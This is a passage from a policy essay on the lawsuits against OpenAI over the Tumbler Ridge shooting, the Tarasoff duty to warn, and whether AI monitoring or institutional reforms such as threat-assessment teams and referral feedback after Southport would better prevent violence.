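Survivors, witnesses, victims' families and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. The victims and families also accuse it of aiding and abetting the attacker. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, the province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a report to the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused. Plaintiffs in other suits blame the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, for overruling such recommendations. OpenAI denies this, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI confirms that it flagged, reviewed and banned the attacker's account and decided not to call the police, so the main factual dispute is over who made that decision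 and why.

Witnesses to the shooting filed 30 of the suits at the start of September 2026. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation. The province filed its own claim later that month. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia because they concerned the province's police, mental health treatment, gun rules and schools.

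On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to seal the conversations quoted in the suits, apart from narrow redactions such as guidance on making weapons. OpenAI had cited the police investigation to argue for secrecy, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for it, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

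The public could read OpenAI's main legal argument four days later. The company denies having the "special duty to warn" that a therapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to the blog post Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It had filed its motion to dismiss weeks earlier, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The motion was still pending on 8 December.

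A Florida court may have to decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn about the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman is suing the company over the shooting, and OpenAI has replied that it could not have known his plans and had no such duty, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Would a phone call have prevented the attack?

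British Columbia says in its claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Eby has gone further, saying he believes the victims would not have been shot if OpenAI had reported its suspicions, according to Island Social Trends.

A report from OpenAI would have told the police about the violent scenarios, which they had not seen. They already knew about the guns and the police visits; as far as anyone has said, OpenAI did not know about the visits. Canadian officers can seize guns, even without a warrant, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone's possession of them is a danger. A judge can then ban that person from having guns for up to five years, which would have covered February 2026. Van Rootselaar's own gun licence had apparently expired in 2024. After the attack, police found several guns in the house, including an unregistered shotgun that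 they believe she used there. Officers who visited in June 2025 might have found some of these guns, if they were already there.

On the other hand, the police already had stronger warnings than a description of imagined violence. They had detained the Tumbler Ridge attacker and taken guns from her home, but the guns were later returned. They had never seized the main gun used at the school, and three days after the attack they did not know where it had come from, according to B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Canadian courts can also issue emergency gun bans, but these last up to 30 days, so one made in June would have expired more than six months before the attack. In England, Lancashire constables drove the future Southport attacker home after hearing him say he had meant to stab someone.

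CKPG Today's *A warning unheeded* (2026) reports that Chad Zummack, a retired RCMP officer, thinks poor training in gun seizures and court deadlines could have led the police to return guns they should have kept. If he is right, the police might have prevented the attack without OpenAI's help, but they might also have made the same mistakes after a call from OpenAI.

The facts that would settle much of this are still secret. In September, the RCMP's commissioner was withholding details of the guns (Bronskill, 2026). Courts have sealed documents that could help explain the earlier seizure and return (Global News, 2026). The province reasonably claims that a call could have prevented the attack, but the public evidence does not support Eby's confidence that it would have.

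OpenAI did not need to be certain before contacting the police. Suppose, for illustration, that a report had a one-in-ten chance of stopping the attack. With eight lives at stake, that would easily justify an afternoon of an officer's time. But the company needed a rule for every account that looked like this one. If one such account in 1,000 belonged to a future killer, police would have to look into 10,000 people for each attack they prevented, given the same one-in-ten chance. At three hours each, that would occupy about 17 officers for a year. Many people would still accept that to save eight lives, as long as the visits did little harm and did not keep officers from more urgent work.

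### What changed after the attack

O'Leary told Solomon that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it to the police under its newer criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and the company can refer someone even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI had begun consulting experts on the criteria "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but got no answer. The date matters because, if OpenAI relaxed its criteria before February, it could have reviewed its recent bans and found this account in time.

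On 4 March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to set up a direct contact with the RCMP and to reconsider previously flagged cases, according to Solomon's statement in Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm that it would reconsider old cases. The company made about 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day, but that figure doesn't show what the police did with them.

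Canadian ministers had threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not change quickly, according to The Logic. Canada's privacy law allows but does not require companies to disclose personal information to the authorities when they believe there is a risk of significant harm. In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026). The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and introduce crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI safety group, thinks its effectiveness depends on the details. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill, though it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press'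 *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands": when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He preferred to judge each person by whether their act or omission helped to cause the harm, and whether they had a good excuse, such as having no choice or not knowing, though ignorance is a poor excuse if the person ought to have known. He rejected simply blaming whoever is formally in charge, because this can punish someone who had no real control. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because this lets every individual off.

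Thompson's test gives different answers at different points between ChatGPT and the police. The classifier, the software that sorts conversations into dangerous and harmless, did detect the account. It can't be morally responsible, but the people who set its threshold can. A reviewer who urged the company to call the police has a good defence, and one who saw the danger but kept quiet has a weaker one. Whoever made the final decision could still have called the police, so their defence depends on whether the messages really gave no sign of an imminent plan. The police could not act on messages they had never seen, but it is fair to ask them about the guns. Several of these people could be at fault for the same deaths, and one person's fault would not excuse another's.

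OpenAI's failure also differed from the one at Southport, where the agencies could not agree on who was in charge. OpenAI had and used a procedure for deciding whether to call the police, but nobody there was responsible for the danger after that decision. Banning the account stopped Van Rootselaar from using it but did nothing to protect the people around her, much as a council can close a child's case while the child is still in danger.

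The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described a related problem, which she calls a moral crumple zone, in which blame falls on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was in control. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but not the company.

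So far nobody at OpenAI has suffered that fate over Tumbler Ridge. The plaintiffs are suing the company and its chief executive, and they portray the reviewers as having been right. In future, a police officer may be the person most exposed to it. Suppose OpenAI refers a user who has described a shooting without naming a place or date. An officer visits, meets a polite teenager who says it was fiction, and closes the case. If the teenager later kills someone, the record will show that the company reported the danger and the officer dismissed it. The officer had no say in the company's criteria and may have seen only a few lines of the conversation. But an officer who could have searched for guns and did not would deserve some of the blame, because Elish's idea applies only to the extent that a person lacked control.

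### Does a logged flag make anyone answerable?

Sceptics expect AI monitoring to weaken accountability by adding another organisation that can blame the others. The lawsuits partly support this view. OpenAI argues that the case is about British Columbia's police, health care and schools, while the province, which is responsible for many of those services, is suing OpenAI. Anna Lilly, a communications professional, discussed this point in Daily Hive's *Before suing OpenAI, B.C. Government needs to look in the mirror* (2026).

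Yet the flag also left a dated record. Without it, the families could not have shown that anybody at OpenAI saw a sign of danger eight months before the attack, and their case against the company would have been much weaker. The record has led to dozens of lawsuits and a public apology from Altman. Records that don't come from AI can have the same effect. In 2022 the US government agreed to pay $127.5 million to settle claims by victims of the Parkland shooting and their families over tips that the FBI had mishandled.

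Outsiders can use a company's logs only if they can read them, and a company that expects to keep its logs secret has less reason to fear them. British Columbia asked OpenAI for the attacker's chat history, and the company refused. The public learned about the staff debate from a newspaper, and about many of the conversations from leaks and then a judge's order.

The sceptics and their critics are describing different periods. The flag made OpenAI far more answerable after the attack than it would otherwise have been, but in the eight months before, it did not make anyone responsible for finding out whether Van Rootselaar was dangerous and acting on it. Fear of a lawsuit could make the next company more careful, but that company might respond by reporting more users without asking whether anyone can help them.

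Liability for ignoring a known danger can also discourage a company from looking for dangers. Brian McQuinn, who studies AI and conflict at the University of Regina, told Q107 that social media companies had cut their safety staff after Elon Musk bought Twitter. "If you don't know, then you can't be held responsible," he said. If a court found OpenAI liable only because its software had flagged the account, a rival that scanned nothing would be safer from lawsuits. A court could avoid this by asking what a reasonable company would have looked for, but it would then have to decide how much surveillance of users is reasonable.

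### The Tarasoff ruling

OpenAI compares itself with a psychotherapist because of a Californian case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital, that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore told the campus police and asked them to detain Poddar. Officers held him briefly, thought he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered staff to take no further steps to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

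American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with their patients. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. That might mean warning the potential victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The court did not impose this duty to warn on the campus police, who had no such relationship with the patient or the victim.

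California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists there can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Some other states also require a warning, while others only permit one.

Moore passed on his warning, but the police and his superior then left Poddar free. The court's remedy was to warn the person with the strongest reason to act. Tarasoff could have left town or stayed with friends. An AI company would often be unable to warn the victim, because someone who describes a school shooting may not identify one. O'Leary's explanation of the new criteria suggests that the conversations OpenAI flagged in June 2025 did not set out a target, means and date. If they named no victim, a Californian therapist who heard the same things might have had no duty to warn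 anyone. A broader duty would have sent the information to the police, who already knew that Van Rootselaar was in difficulty.

A chatbot company resembles a therapist in some ways that could justify treating them alike. People confide in both, and the company may be the only one to know of a threat. It may also be able to identify the user. But a therapist has training, knows the patient and can offer treatment, while a reviewer at OpenAI has a transcript from a stranger who might be writing fiction. Vincent Paquin, a psychiatrist at McGill University, told Q107 that ChatGPT is a commercial product that no regulator has approved for health care. That is a reason not to trust it with patients, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI should stay silent about a threat.

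### Did duties to warn reduce homicide?

William Clark, a judge in *Tarasoff*, warned in his dissent that the duty would lead to more violence. He argued that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, so therapists would have less chance to help them.

The economist Griffin Edwards tested that prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). American states had adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and in different forms. Edwards compared changes in homicide rates in states that made warnings mandatory with changes elsewhere, using a statistical model that removes lasting differences between states. He estimated that mandatory laws increased homicides by 5%. The laws could have this effect if patients kept silent, as Clark predicted, or if therapists turned away patients who might expose them to a lawsuit.

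The study is a useful warning that a duty to report can backfire, but its estimate is hard to accept as it stands. Most killers have not recently confided in a therapist. If the laws could affect the treatment of one killer in ten, homicides by that group would have to rise by half to increase the total by 5%. American homicide rates rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s as the crack cocaine trade grew and declined, at different times in different places. If states adopted mandatory laws just before homicide rose for another reason, Edwards could have mistaken that rise for an effect of the law. The data were state totals, which cannot show whether any particular killer had avoided therapy.

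The result is evidence against the assumption that more warnings must mean fewer deaths. Counting the homicides prevented by therapists' warnings would not be enough to test that assumption, because the count would leave out people who never told a therapist anything.

### What would a duty on AI companies do?

In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, published on the website of a Canadian technology law clinic, Danielle Giansante (2026) argues for a legal duty to report. She points out that banks must report suspected money laundering and that health professionals have reporting duties too. She thinks no institution should set its own standard when public safety is at risk. Her criticism of the present arrangement is sound, because OpenAI wrote the test, applied it and for months was the only organisation that knew the result. But banks' experience shows that a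 reporting duty can fill a government's files with useless reports, as in Takáts's model of crying wolf.

If a new duty had led OpenAI to report one in 100,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, the police would have received 8,000 reports a week, about 500 times the company's recent number of referrals. The threshold for reporting therefore matters more than whether the duty exists. Sharon Bauer, a privacy lawyer in Toronto, told Q107 that a standard below "imminent" could stigmatise people who were never dangerous, while one that was too high would miss real threats. OpenAI has also said that frequent referrals could cause a young person "distress" if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a law firm that was calling on OpenAI to disclose what it knew. The company's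 concern is reasonable, since police visits prompted by school software have frightened families.

The effect on privacy depends on whether the law requires companies to search. If they had to report only threats they already knew about, most conversations would stay unread, but companies would have a reason to stop looking. Requiring them to search would make every user a possible suspect, including someone writing a crime novel or describing an abusive partner. American law on child abuse images requires reporting but not searching. It is a poor guide to conversations, though, because software can match a known image without interpreting anyone's thoughts.

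Users might also become less candid. A person with violent fantasies who expects a police visit may say nothing to a chatbot, or may move to one that nobody monitors. OpenAI says Van Rootselaar complained about the updated ChatGPT in autumn 2025 and wrote that she would use another company's AI, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. A duty on every company would reduce the temptation to switch, but it wouldn't cover someone running an openly available model on their own computer.

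How much harm that silence would do depends on how the chatbot responds to a confession. A patient who stops talking to a therapist may lose treatment that works, whereas a user who stops talking to ChatGPT loses a suggestion to seek help. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar that suggestion more than 500 times, and it did not prevent the attack. Her candour was useful mainly because it gave a person at OpenAI a chance to intervene. Users who would never hurt anyone may benefit more from being able to discuss frightening thoughts without a police visit.

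Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. This would take the decision away from a company with a reputation to protect. Experts in violence could also tell a fantasy from a plan better than most software companies. But referring cases to them would add another handover before anyone visited the user, and an expert panel could itself become slow or cautious. The panel would also need access to local police records to know, for example, that officers had once removed guns from the user's home.

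Paquin suggested that Canada look to a California law that requires large AI companies to report potentially catastrophic uses of their systems to the state. The law defines a catastrophe as at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. The Tumbler Ridge attack, which killed eight people and wounded 25, would not have met that threshold.

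## What would repairing the institutions involve, and where could AI help?

A report from an AI company, like one from a teacher, protects people only if someone takes on the case. Some schools and police forces have set up teams to do this, and the British government is considering who should take on cases like the Southport attacker's.

### Threat assessment in Virginia's schools

Behavioural threat assessment is a way to work out whether someone who has made a threat means to carry it out, and to address what led to the threat. Virginia requires its public schools to use it. Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia developed the best-known version.

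In their model, the team that assesses a threat is also responsible for acting on it. The team usually includes a school administrator, a counsellor or psychologist and a police officer who works with the school. It interviews the pupil and any witnesses. If the threat was a joke or an outburst, the matter can end once the pupil explains or apologises. If the pupil seems to intend harm, the team protects and warns the possible victims. For the most serious threats, it also arranges a mental health assessment and writes a safety plan.

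The University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research* summarises a randomised trial of the threat assessment model. Schools in the control group were almost three times as likely to suspend a pupil for more than ten days, and seven times as likely to remove one. Keeping a pupil in school keeps them near adults who know about the threat, though it doesn't prove that anyone is safer. The Southport attacker's first school expelled him, and he later returned with a knife.

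Cornell, Sheras and colleagues, in *A Retrospective Study of School Safety Conditions in High Schools*, compared 95 Virginia high schools that used the model with 131 that used other methods and 54 that had no threat assessment. Pupils at schools using the model reported less bullying and were more willing to ask for help. The schools had chosen their own approach, however, so better-run schools may have been more likely to choose the model.

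None of this shows that the teams prevent attacks. The National Institute of Justice's *Student Threat Assessment* (2021) reports that in about 97% of cases across Virginia, the pupil never tried to carry out the threat, and that nobody was seriously hurt. But the state's schools had not had a pupil killed for many years, and most threats are never carried out anyway. The full report of that research, Cornell and Maeng's *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy* (2020), discloses that Cornell is the model's main developer.

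The research also found that a legal duty to set up threat assessment teams can produce teams that do very little. In the 2017–18 school year, 24% of schools carried out no formal threat assessments. Some, especially primary schools, may have had no threats to assess. But 13% of schools said their team never met, and another 10% said it met once. Only 53% of high school staff knew their school had a process for assessing threats, so many of the others would not have known where to report a concern.

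### Police and psychiatrists in one unit

Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre deals with people who stalk, harass or threaten public figures. It opened in 2006 as a police unit with full-time psychiatric staff from the NHS, according to James, Farnham and Wilson's *Fixated Threat Assessment Centre*. Many of the people it deals with are seriously ill and, in the centre's words, have "fallen through the care net".

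A police officer in the unit can find out what someone has done, while a nurse or psychiatrist can find out whether a clinic is treating them and press it to act. In an early series of 100 cases of moderate or high concern, 86% of the people had a psychotic illness. After the centre stepped in, local hospitals admitted 57% and community psychiatric teams took on another 26%.

The centre's staff rated the concern as low afterwards in 80% of those cases, but they were judging their own work. James and Farnham (2016) used a better measure in *Outcome and Efficacy of Interventions by a Public Figure Threat Assessment and Management Unit*, counting worrying behaviour and police call-outs before and after the centre's involvement. Even a large fall in these counts would be hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people come to the centre's attention at their worst and might have improved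 anyway. The hospital admissions are more persuasive evidence, since another service had to agree that each patient needed care.

Barry-Walsh, James and Mullen (2020), in *Fixated Threat Assessment Centers*, say that identifying which individuals will become seriously violent is a "hopeless task". They would rather help everyone in the group such people come from. This makes false positives much less harmful, because a sick person who would never have attacked anyone still benefits from treatment. Several countries have extended the model to people at risk of carrying out attacks alone because of a grievance.

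A unit like this might have helped in Nottingham, where the police held a warrant for Valdo Calocane and a mental health team had discharged him. It is less clear what the unit could have done about the Southport attacker. His diagnosis was autism, and no hospital treatment for autism would have removed the danger. One question for the second phase of the Southport Inquiry is whether mental health law gives services enough power over a young person who is dangerous but can't be detained under it.

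### Telling the sender what happened

A cheaper repair is to tell people what happened to their referrals. A teacher who learns that the police have closed a case knows that the child is once again her school's responsibility. Safeguarding Network's *Prevent, violence fixation and the children falling between services* (2026) says, "A closed Prevent referral should never become a closed safeguarding concern." The teacher can also object if the police misunderstood something, and may write a better referral next time.

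The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In the monitoring experiments, people who expected feedback on their own performance worked harder, but they were watching machines, not referring children. Feedback also can't help if the person who made the referral has nothing to offer the child. The school that reported the Southport attacker knew he was still dangerous, but it needed somebody else to help.

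According to the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026), counter-terrorism police are checking whether the law allows them to routinely share information about closed Prevent cases. The Home Office planned to set minimum requirements for sharing this information in guidance due in autumn 2026. It also wants schools' Prevent training to cover what happens after a referral.

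### The plans after Southport

The government published that response in July 2026. It agreed with all 67 of the inquiry's recommendations and accepted the 30 that central government has to carry out. Some changes were already in place, including a rule that a senior police officer must approve any decision to close the case of someone referred to Prevent for a second time. That rule would have applied to the Southport attacker twice in 2021.

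Other commitments are weaker. The inquiry wanted health services to record every agreed action with a deadline and a person responsible. The health department and NHS England have until March 2027 to look for gaps in existing guidance and consider how to encourage this record-keeping.

The Home Office has set up a taskforce to study how agencies decide who is responsible for a case, particularly when one agency hands it to another. The Police Foundation complained that the taskforce came a year after it was first recommended, and that it sits in the Home Office instead of at the centre of government. The location matters because the taskforce will need cooperation from schools, councils and the NHS, which the Home Office doesn't run.

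Phase 2 of the Southport Inquiry began in July 2026. Its *Approach to the Phase 2 Terms of Reference* (2026) lists questions about people aged 25 or under who may commit extreme violence without being driven mainly by ideology. The inquiry asks which single agency or structure should record, monitor and coordinate help for dangerous children, and whether public services should share one tool for assessing risk. Its questions about detection include whether there are lawful ways to spot worrying patterns in what people search for and buy.

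Witnesses have disagreed about who should take these cases. Kate Dixon, a director at the Department for Education, told the inquiry that Prevent was "not working" for schools and that the government should expand it to cover such cases (Lucas, 2026, *'Expanded' prevent system needed, says DfE boss*). An adviser to the Local Government Association asked for guidance so that councils would not have to decide whether a violent person is a potential terrorist (Merrick, 2026, *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance*). The Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026) proposes that local safeguarding teams that include counter-terrorism police assess every child first.

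An advantage of the Commissioner's proposal is that local teams can arrange ordinary help, such as a social worker or a school place. However, these teams exist mainly to protect children from harm, which is why the Southport attacker's case was closed. The education department is consulting on how to make the teams consider the danger a child poses to others.

With a shared tool, staff in different services would at least ask the same questions. NHS England warns that existing tools may not suit every child and can overestimate or underestimate the danger. NHS England would leave the final judgement to professionals, as the more successful child protection trials of the risk score did.

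### One more place to send a case?

A new agency could become one more stop on the "merry-go-round". Schools would refer children to it, it would set a threshold to limit its caseload, and it would send most of the children back. Other services might also do less once they knew a specialist body existed. Lord Laming made a similar point about the child protection register. The inquiry seems aware of the danger, because it also asks how to make agencies manage a risk and "not just refer it on to others".

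Whether this happens depends partly on staffing. About 71% of the 4,715 children referred to Prevent in a year, roughly 3,350, had no clear ideology. If the agency kept each case open for six months, it would have about 1,675 open at a time. At 20 cases per caseworker, it would need 84 caseworkers, which a national service could afford. But referrals would probably rise once schools no longer had to describe a child as a possible terrorist. If they tripled and the agency still had 84 caseworkers, each would have about 60 cases, or the agency would have to turn most children away.

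The rules for closing a case also matter. An agency that can close a case by writing to another service will behave much as Prevent did. If it has to keep the case until a named person elsewhere accepts it in writing, it can't get rid of the risk so easily. Cases would pile up if no other service accepted them, but managers could then count the children affected.

### The case for adding AI first

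Supporters of AI monitoring can reply that children in danger now can't wait for these repairs. The child in Missouri who had searched for a fatal dose needed help that evening. Phase 2 will not report until spring 2027, and ministers will then need time to respond. The government is also working on better school places for excluded children who may be dangerous, and expects to finish in September 2029. A boy who is 13 today will be about 16 by then. A school can install scanning software in a term.

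Software can also send warnings outside an institution that ignores them. If a safeguarding hub keeps closing a school's referrals, the system could copy each serious flag to an inspector or another outside body. Warnings would also no longer depend solely on staff, who may be reluctant to accuse a colleague or upset a powerful parent.

A system that records every flag and the response to it can expose neglect and create pressure for reform. Some evidence for this comes from REACH VET, a suicide prevention programme for veterans, where far more of the flagged patients were contacted once managers were tracking how staff responded.

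These are good arguments, but the second and third don't depend on AI. A school could send copies of its teachers' referrals to an inspector, and a safeguarding hub could log how it responds to them, without scanning anyone's messages. Some of the repairs are also as quick as buying software. A head teacher can name someone to handle every concern, set a deadline and tell teachers what happened, without waiting for a new law.

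Monitoring also uses money and time that could go into repair. Lawrence, Kansas, paid for Gaggle's software and then had to check about 800 alerts that turned out to be non-issues. If each took half an hour, that was about 400 hours of staff time, or ten working weeks. Loss of trust is harder to measure, but if monitoring stops pupils confiding in adults, as Durham's school board feared, the school becomes worse at noticing warnings.

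The case against waiting for reform before using AI monitoring is strongest for suicide, because a pupil may type something they have told nobody. A school has no reason to wait for national reform if it has a counsellor ready to respond, but otherwise the alerts would go to staff who can't deal with them, or to the police.

### A school system that can fail a test

Suppose a district of 10,000 pupils wants to scan school accounts for signs of suicide or violence. It could agree in advance to the conditions in the table, and stop if it can't meet them.

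| Condition | How to check it | The failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Every flag has a named owner and a named deputy | Pick 50 flags at random and ask staff who owned each | Southport witnesses could not say who had been responsible |
| An adult speaks to the pupil by the end of the next school day, or at once if life is at risk | Ask the adult what the pupil said | The attacker's new school left his safeguarding record unopened |
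| The owner has the authority and staff to act | Count how many agreed actions happened within two weeks | Chicago's commanders received names but little guidance or follow-up |
| The sender hears the outcome within a week and can challenge it | Ask senders what happened to their last concern | Police officers rarely learned what the safeguarding hub did |
| Flags stay within a weekly limit that matches staff time | Compare hours needed with hours available | Unsorted reports can crowd out real dangers |
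| Similar schools without the software provide a comparison | Publish results for both groups | Companies count alerts as lives saved |

The deadline needs the most care. English social workers met their deadlines by copying text between forms and closing cases early, so the district should check what people did as well as how quickly. "The sender" includes the company's reviewers, who can't learn which alerts were useless unless the school tells them. It should also include any teacher who raised the same concern.

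The district can calculate the limit on flags. Suppose a counsellor has ten hours a week for this work, a false alarm takes half an hour, and a real problem takes five hours. If a third of flags are real, as in Lawrence, the average flag takes

(2/3 × 0.5) + (1/3 × 5) = 2 hours,

so the counsellor can handle five a week. Lawrence received about 28 a week, which would need nearly six such counsellors. When flags exceed the limit, the district has to add staff or narrow what the software looks for. Narrowing the search will miss some children, and the district should say publicly which kinds of warning it has stopped looking for.

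The most informative trial for comparing the software with the repairs would randomly divide schools into four groups. One would get the software, and another would get the repairs: a named owner, a deadline, staff and feedback for concerns that people raise. The third would get both, and the fourth neither. If the repairs worked as well alone as with the software, districts could avoid buying the software. If the software helped only in schools with the repairs, districts would know to pay for the repairs first.

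Deaths and attacks are too rare to measure in such a trial unless it covers millions of pupils. But researchers could anonymously ask pupils whether they had seriously considered suicide and, if so, whether an adult at school had helped them. This would include pupils whom neither the software nor the staff had noticed. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who were helped would take about 290 of these pupils in each group, and more if pupils at the same school tended to give similar answers. The survey could also ask all pupils whether they would confide in an adult, which would show whether monitoring had damaged trust.

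England could build some of these conditions into regulation. Its education department plans to consult on a certificate for filtering and monitoring products. From September 2027, Ofsted's inspections will cover whether schools have checked their systems in the past year. A certificate can show that software detects what it should, but inspectors would have to ask the school who responds to the alerts.

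### Software aimed at the later steps

AI could also help after someone notices a warning sign, for example by bringing together what different services already know about the case. A constable who finds a boy with a knife on a bus could receive half a page listing the earlier times he was found with a knife, threatened someone or attacked someone, with a link to each original record.

The British government is building some of the systems needed. A new national police database will replace a 50-year-old one, and another service should combine data from different forces. A single health record for each patient in England is in early design, and officials have not yet decided how it could include warnings from other agencies. None of this requires AI, but a language model could summarize long files. The summary might leave out a crucial fact, as the human risk assessments of Calocane did,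 or repeat an old mistake such as treating autism as an excuse for violence.

The closest test of this idea is the Colorado child protection trial, which condensed a family's history into a score. A written summary might do better or worse. Police forces could test one cheaply by giving officers a staged incident, showing the summary to half of them, and comparing the two groups' decisions.

A second use is to find cases that services closed without anyone acting. Prevent closed the Southport attacker's first case because it was relying on other agencies, one of which soon closed its own file. A program could have flagged the case for review by checking, two months after each closure, whether the services named in the decision were still involved. Some checks need only a simple database search, such as one for court warrants that the police have not carried out after 30 days. AI would be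 useful where the reason for closing a case has to be found in a page of notes.

Shabana Mahmood, then Home Secretary, told Parliament in April 2026 that officials and counter-terrorism police had gone back over old Prevent cases after Southport and reassessed the danger where necessary. They did this by hand, but software could continuously do a first pass. About 3,700 of the 4,715 child referrals closed without going further. If the software flagged 5% of them, reviewers would read about 186 files a year, or fewer than four a week.

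REACH VET is again the closest test of tracking whether staff respond, and it had no detectable effect on deaths. A search for closed cases would need the same safeguards as any other monitoring, including someone who has to deal with what it finds. Staff might also learn to write notes that pass the program's checks. Phoning the person who made the referral to ask whether anything had happened could catch this.
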